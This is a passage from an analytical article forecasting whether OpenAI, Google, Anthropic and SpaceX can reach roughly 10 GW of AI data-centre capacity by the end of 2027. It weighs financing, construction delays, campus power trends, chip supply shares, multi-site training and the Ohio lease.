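Anthropic's later commitments are much larger. Its November filing lists $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due within a year, enough to rent 5 to 7 GW for that whole year. Even if some of that capacity starts late, Anthropic may not be far behind OpenAI at the end of 2027.

Investors have become more nervous since Epoch AI's study came out in August. The PHLX index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. A fall in share prices doesn't cancel loans that investors have already committed, and these loans probably cover much of the capacity that will open in the first half of 2027. But lenders pay out the money for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Any company that still needs to finance chips for late 2027 also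 faces a worse market. This affects OpenAI more than Google or Microsoft, because OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses.

### A two-month margin

A plan for 12 GW leaves little room for delay. If OpenAI is growing 2.5-fold a year and everything arrives four months late, which was the median delay for the five campuses in 2026, its capacity at the end of 2027 will be what it had planned for the end of August:

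12 ÷ 2.5^(4/12) = 8.8 GW

It would still reach 10 GW with an average delay of up to about two and a half months.

Even if each of the five conditions looks likely, all five together may not be. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. They are not really independent, because a strong market for AI makes money, chips and sites all easier to get, which raises the combined chance. OpenAI can also sometimes replace a late site with rented capacity elsewhere. But a shortage that delays one supplier often delays them all.

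OpenAI may soon lower its forecast. After the elections of 3 November, its executives discussed whether to review their expectations for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Radar Digital. The company had announced no decision by 6 November. New restrictions mainly affect later capacity, so a large cut for 2027 would probably have other causes as well.

### Three ways to forecast

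Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single campus has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's whole fleet grew at that rate from 1.9 GW, it would reach 10 GW at the end of 2027. If it kept tripling each year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would reach 17 GW by then.

The last column extends the campus trend, a line through only six past records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record. The trend also fits poorly with the projects that Epoch AI knows about.

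| Date | Largest campus expected | IT power | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1,700 MW |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 1,676 MW | 3,400 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 4,100 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 4,600 MW |

The three campuses due in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether growth will really slow, because its estimates could be off by a factor of 1.4 in power and six months in date. A very fast new project could also appear. But even 1.4 times the estimate for Fairwater Wisconsin is 3.2 GW, below the 4.6 GW that the trend predicts, and a campus that isn't under construction yet would have to go from bare land to 4.6 GW in 17 months. Colossus 2 took 15 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. The size of the largest campus will therefore probably grow more slowly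 from 2027 on. A company can keep expanding its fleet at the old rate only by building or renting at more sites.

Epoch AI's data list a dozen sites that OpenAI uses or will use. The table assumes that capacity at the Shackelford County site grows steadily from early 2027 until the site is completed in late 2028. It includes the full capacity of the sites that OpenAI shares with Microsoft, so it may overstate OpenAI's share of those.

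| Site | IT power, late 2026 | End of 2027, if on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.82 GW | 0.82 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.64 GW | 0.64 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.37 GW | 0.74 GW |
| Shackelford County | 0 | 0.8 GW |
| Stargate UAE (United Arab Emirates) | 0 | 0.2 GW |
| Seven smaller sites | 0.69 GW | 0.69 GW |
| Total | 2.5 GW | 3.9 GW |

The other American Stargate campuses might add 1 GW between them, bringing the total to 4.9 GW. A four-month delay would reduce that to about 4.2 GW. Most of the expansion in the Emirates is due in January 2028, just after the deadline.

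OpenAI's spending implies 4.5 to 6 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, but the listed sites have only 2.5 GW, so it must be using many sites that are missing from the list. If the list covers the same share of its capacity at the end of 2027, the 4.2 GW listed for that date implies a total of 7.5 to 10 GW. That assumption is the least certain step in the estimate, because nobody outside the companies knows how fast the unlisted sites are growing.

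A forecaster can also work out how much capacity each necessary input allows and use the smallest result. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* predicts that data centre construction will run ahead of chip production for the next few years, which makes chips the limit. OpenAI got 11% of the chips that started running in 2025. If it gets between 11% and 20% of those that start running in 2027, it will add 2.6 to 5.6 GW that year and end it with 7 to 12 GW.

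The last two methods are better guides than the trend because they account for what already exists, such as half-built halls and TSMC's factories. But both start from the estimate of 4.5 to 6 GW for the end of 2026, so if OpenAI has paid more per gigawatt than that estimate assumes, both results are too high. Allowing for a typical delay, they suggest that OpenAI will be close to 10 GW at the end of 2027 and will probably reach it in the first half of 2028.

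Google has a better chance. It was running about 3.4 GW at the end of 2025, so it would pass 10 GW if it got 15% of the chips that start running worldwide in 2026 and 2027. Its share of the chips that started running in 2025 was about a fifth. DeepMind would have perhaps half of Google's total.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the trend to predict that the largest training cluster would need about 1 GW and have the computing capacity of a million H100s around 2026, then need 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. His forecast for 2026 was close. In late November Colossus 2 had 1.25 GW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e, although its owner rents part of it out and may not use the rest as one cluster. The forecast for 2028 looks much too high for a single campus. The largest campus expected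 by May 2028 has less than 2.5 GW, and even at the ten-month doubling rate, no campus would reach 10 GW until the spring of 2029.

Pilz and colleagues (2025) were more cautious. They analysed 500 AI systems and projected that the largest in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost about $200 billion. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reported that figure as the price of a future data centre, but it covers only the hardware. It comes to $22 billion per gigawatt, not far from the $26 billion that Epoch AI now uses for servers and networks. In the trend Pilz and colleagues found, power doubled every year instead of every ten months. Extended back from 9 GW in mid-2030, that trend gives about 0.8 GW at the end of 2026, which was too low, and 2.1 GW in May 2028, close to the 2.26 GW expected at Fairwater Wisconsin.

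The faster trend has been right so far, but the known projects for 2028 fit the slower one. Both forecasts were for single systems, so they don't directly show how much one company can run across all its sites.

### One campus or several

OpenAI's forecast covers its whole fleet, so the 10 GW can be spread over dozens of sites. Smaller sites work well for answering users' questions, since each request needs only a small group of chips. Most research experiments fit on one site. Only the largest training runs benefit much from a huge campus, and Epoch AI gives this as its reason for tracking the largest sites.

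In such a run, each group of chips works on different examples and then shares its corrections to the model with all the others. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns, and the correction to each one takes two bytes. Each site then has to send 16 trillion bits after every step. Over a connection that carries 100 trillion bits a second, this takes 0.16 seconds, a short delay if the step itself takes ten seconds. Over a connection a hundred times slower, it takes 16 seconds, and the chips spend most of their time waiting. A company can reduce the delay by sharing corrections less often or compressing them, though the model may then learn less from each step.

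Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so splitting a training run between sites works in practice. Doing so requires paying for fast fibre links and makes faults harder to handle. But a company that can't find 3 GW in one place can probably train on three sites of 1 GW each, so the slower growth of the largest campus is a weak reason to doubt the 10 GW target.

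### The Ohio lease

The largest single plan, OpenAI's lease in Pike County, Ohio, will add no computing capacity by the end of 2027. OpenAI (2026) gives its size as about 8 GW of IT power. The 10 GW in many headlines refers to the new energy infrastructure that will supply it. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

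The first 800 MW, due in 2028, can mostly use existing power lines. The other 7.2 GW needs new gas plants and transmission lines, and OpenAI says it also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Finishing it by 2032 means adding about 1.8 GW a year for four years. Colossus 2, the fastest-growing campus so far, added about 1 GW in 13 months.

Nvidia is supporting the project much as Broadcom supports Anthropic's. It will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee part of the financing for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion of that loss, Deutscher reports. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, according to DataCenterNews. Nvidia has a strong reason to take the risk because it expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of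 chips for each generation of equipment installed there.

OpenAI starts paying only when capacity is ready, which protects it if construction is late but also makes the lease weak evidence that OpenAI will ever use 8 GW.

### SpaceX's target

SpaceX wants to grow even faster than OpenAI. It had 1.4 GW of computing capacity in mid-2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, and expected more than 2 GW by the end of the year, according to Bavto (2026). Elon Musk told investors in August that capacity would be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW at the end of 2027. He also gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling, or close to 15 GW allowing for delays, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). By late October he was "highly confident" of building 10 GW in 2027 alone.

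Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* adds the planned 10 GW to an existing 3 GW. The 3 GW figure is too high if it means running chips, because Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites total 1.6 GW in late November. Musk has also given such numbers too early before, by about five months for Colossus 2's first gigawatt.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues nevertheless expect SpaceX to have about 10 GW by the end of 2027. They cite how fast it builds. For example, they expected a new building near Memphis to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its frame started going up in March. They also think SpaceX can finance the expansion by charging $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, since no one else offers so much computing at three to five months' notice. Google pays SpaceX $11 billion a year for 110,000 chips, which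 supports the top of that range because it works out to about $48 billion per gigawatt if they are Blackwell chips. However, customers can leave with 90 days' notice, and prices will stay this high only while computing is scarce.

Chip supply is the main reason to doubt the target. SpaceX plans to use only Nvidia's chips, and adding 8 GW in 2027 would take 44 to 51% of all the Nvidia capacity likely to be running for new customers that year. Musk says he expects "a very significant percentage". Microsoft, Nvidia's largest buyer in 2025, got 21%. With that share, SpaceX would add 3 to 4 GW and finish 2027 with 5 or 6 GW.

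Getting enough electricity is almost as difficult. An extra 8 GW of IT power would need roughly 12 to 14 GW of small gas turbines, about seven times as much as SpaceX assembled at Southaven in a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe more than 30 suppliers of turbines, engines and fuel cells can provide enough. SpaceX would also need permits in many new places, and after the lawsuit over Southaven it can't count on running turbines without them.

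SpaceX has also proposed a 6 GW campus in Arizona, which would have nearly five times the IT power of Colossus 2 if the 6 GW refers to IT power. Even if built as fast as Colossus 2, a site that broke ground in December 2026 would not reach its first gigawatt of facility power until early 2028.
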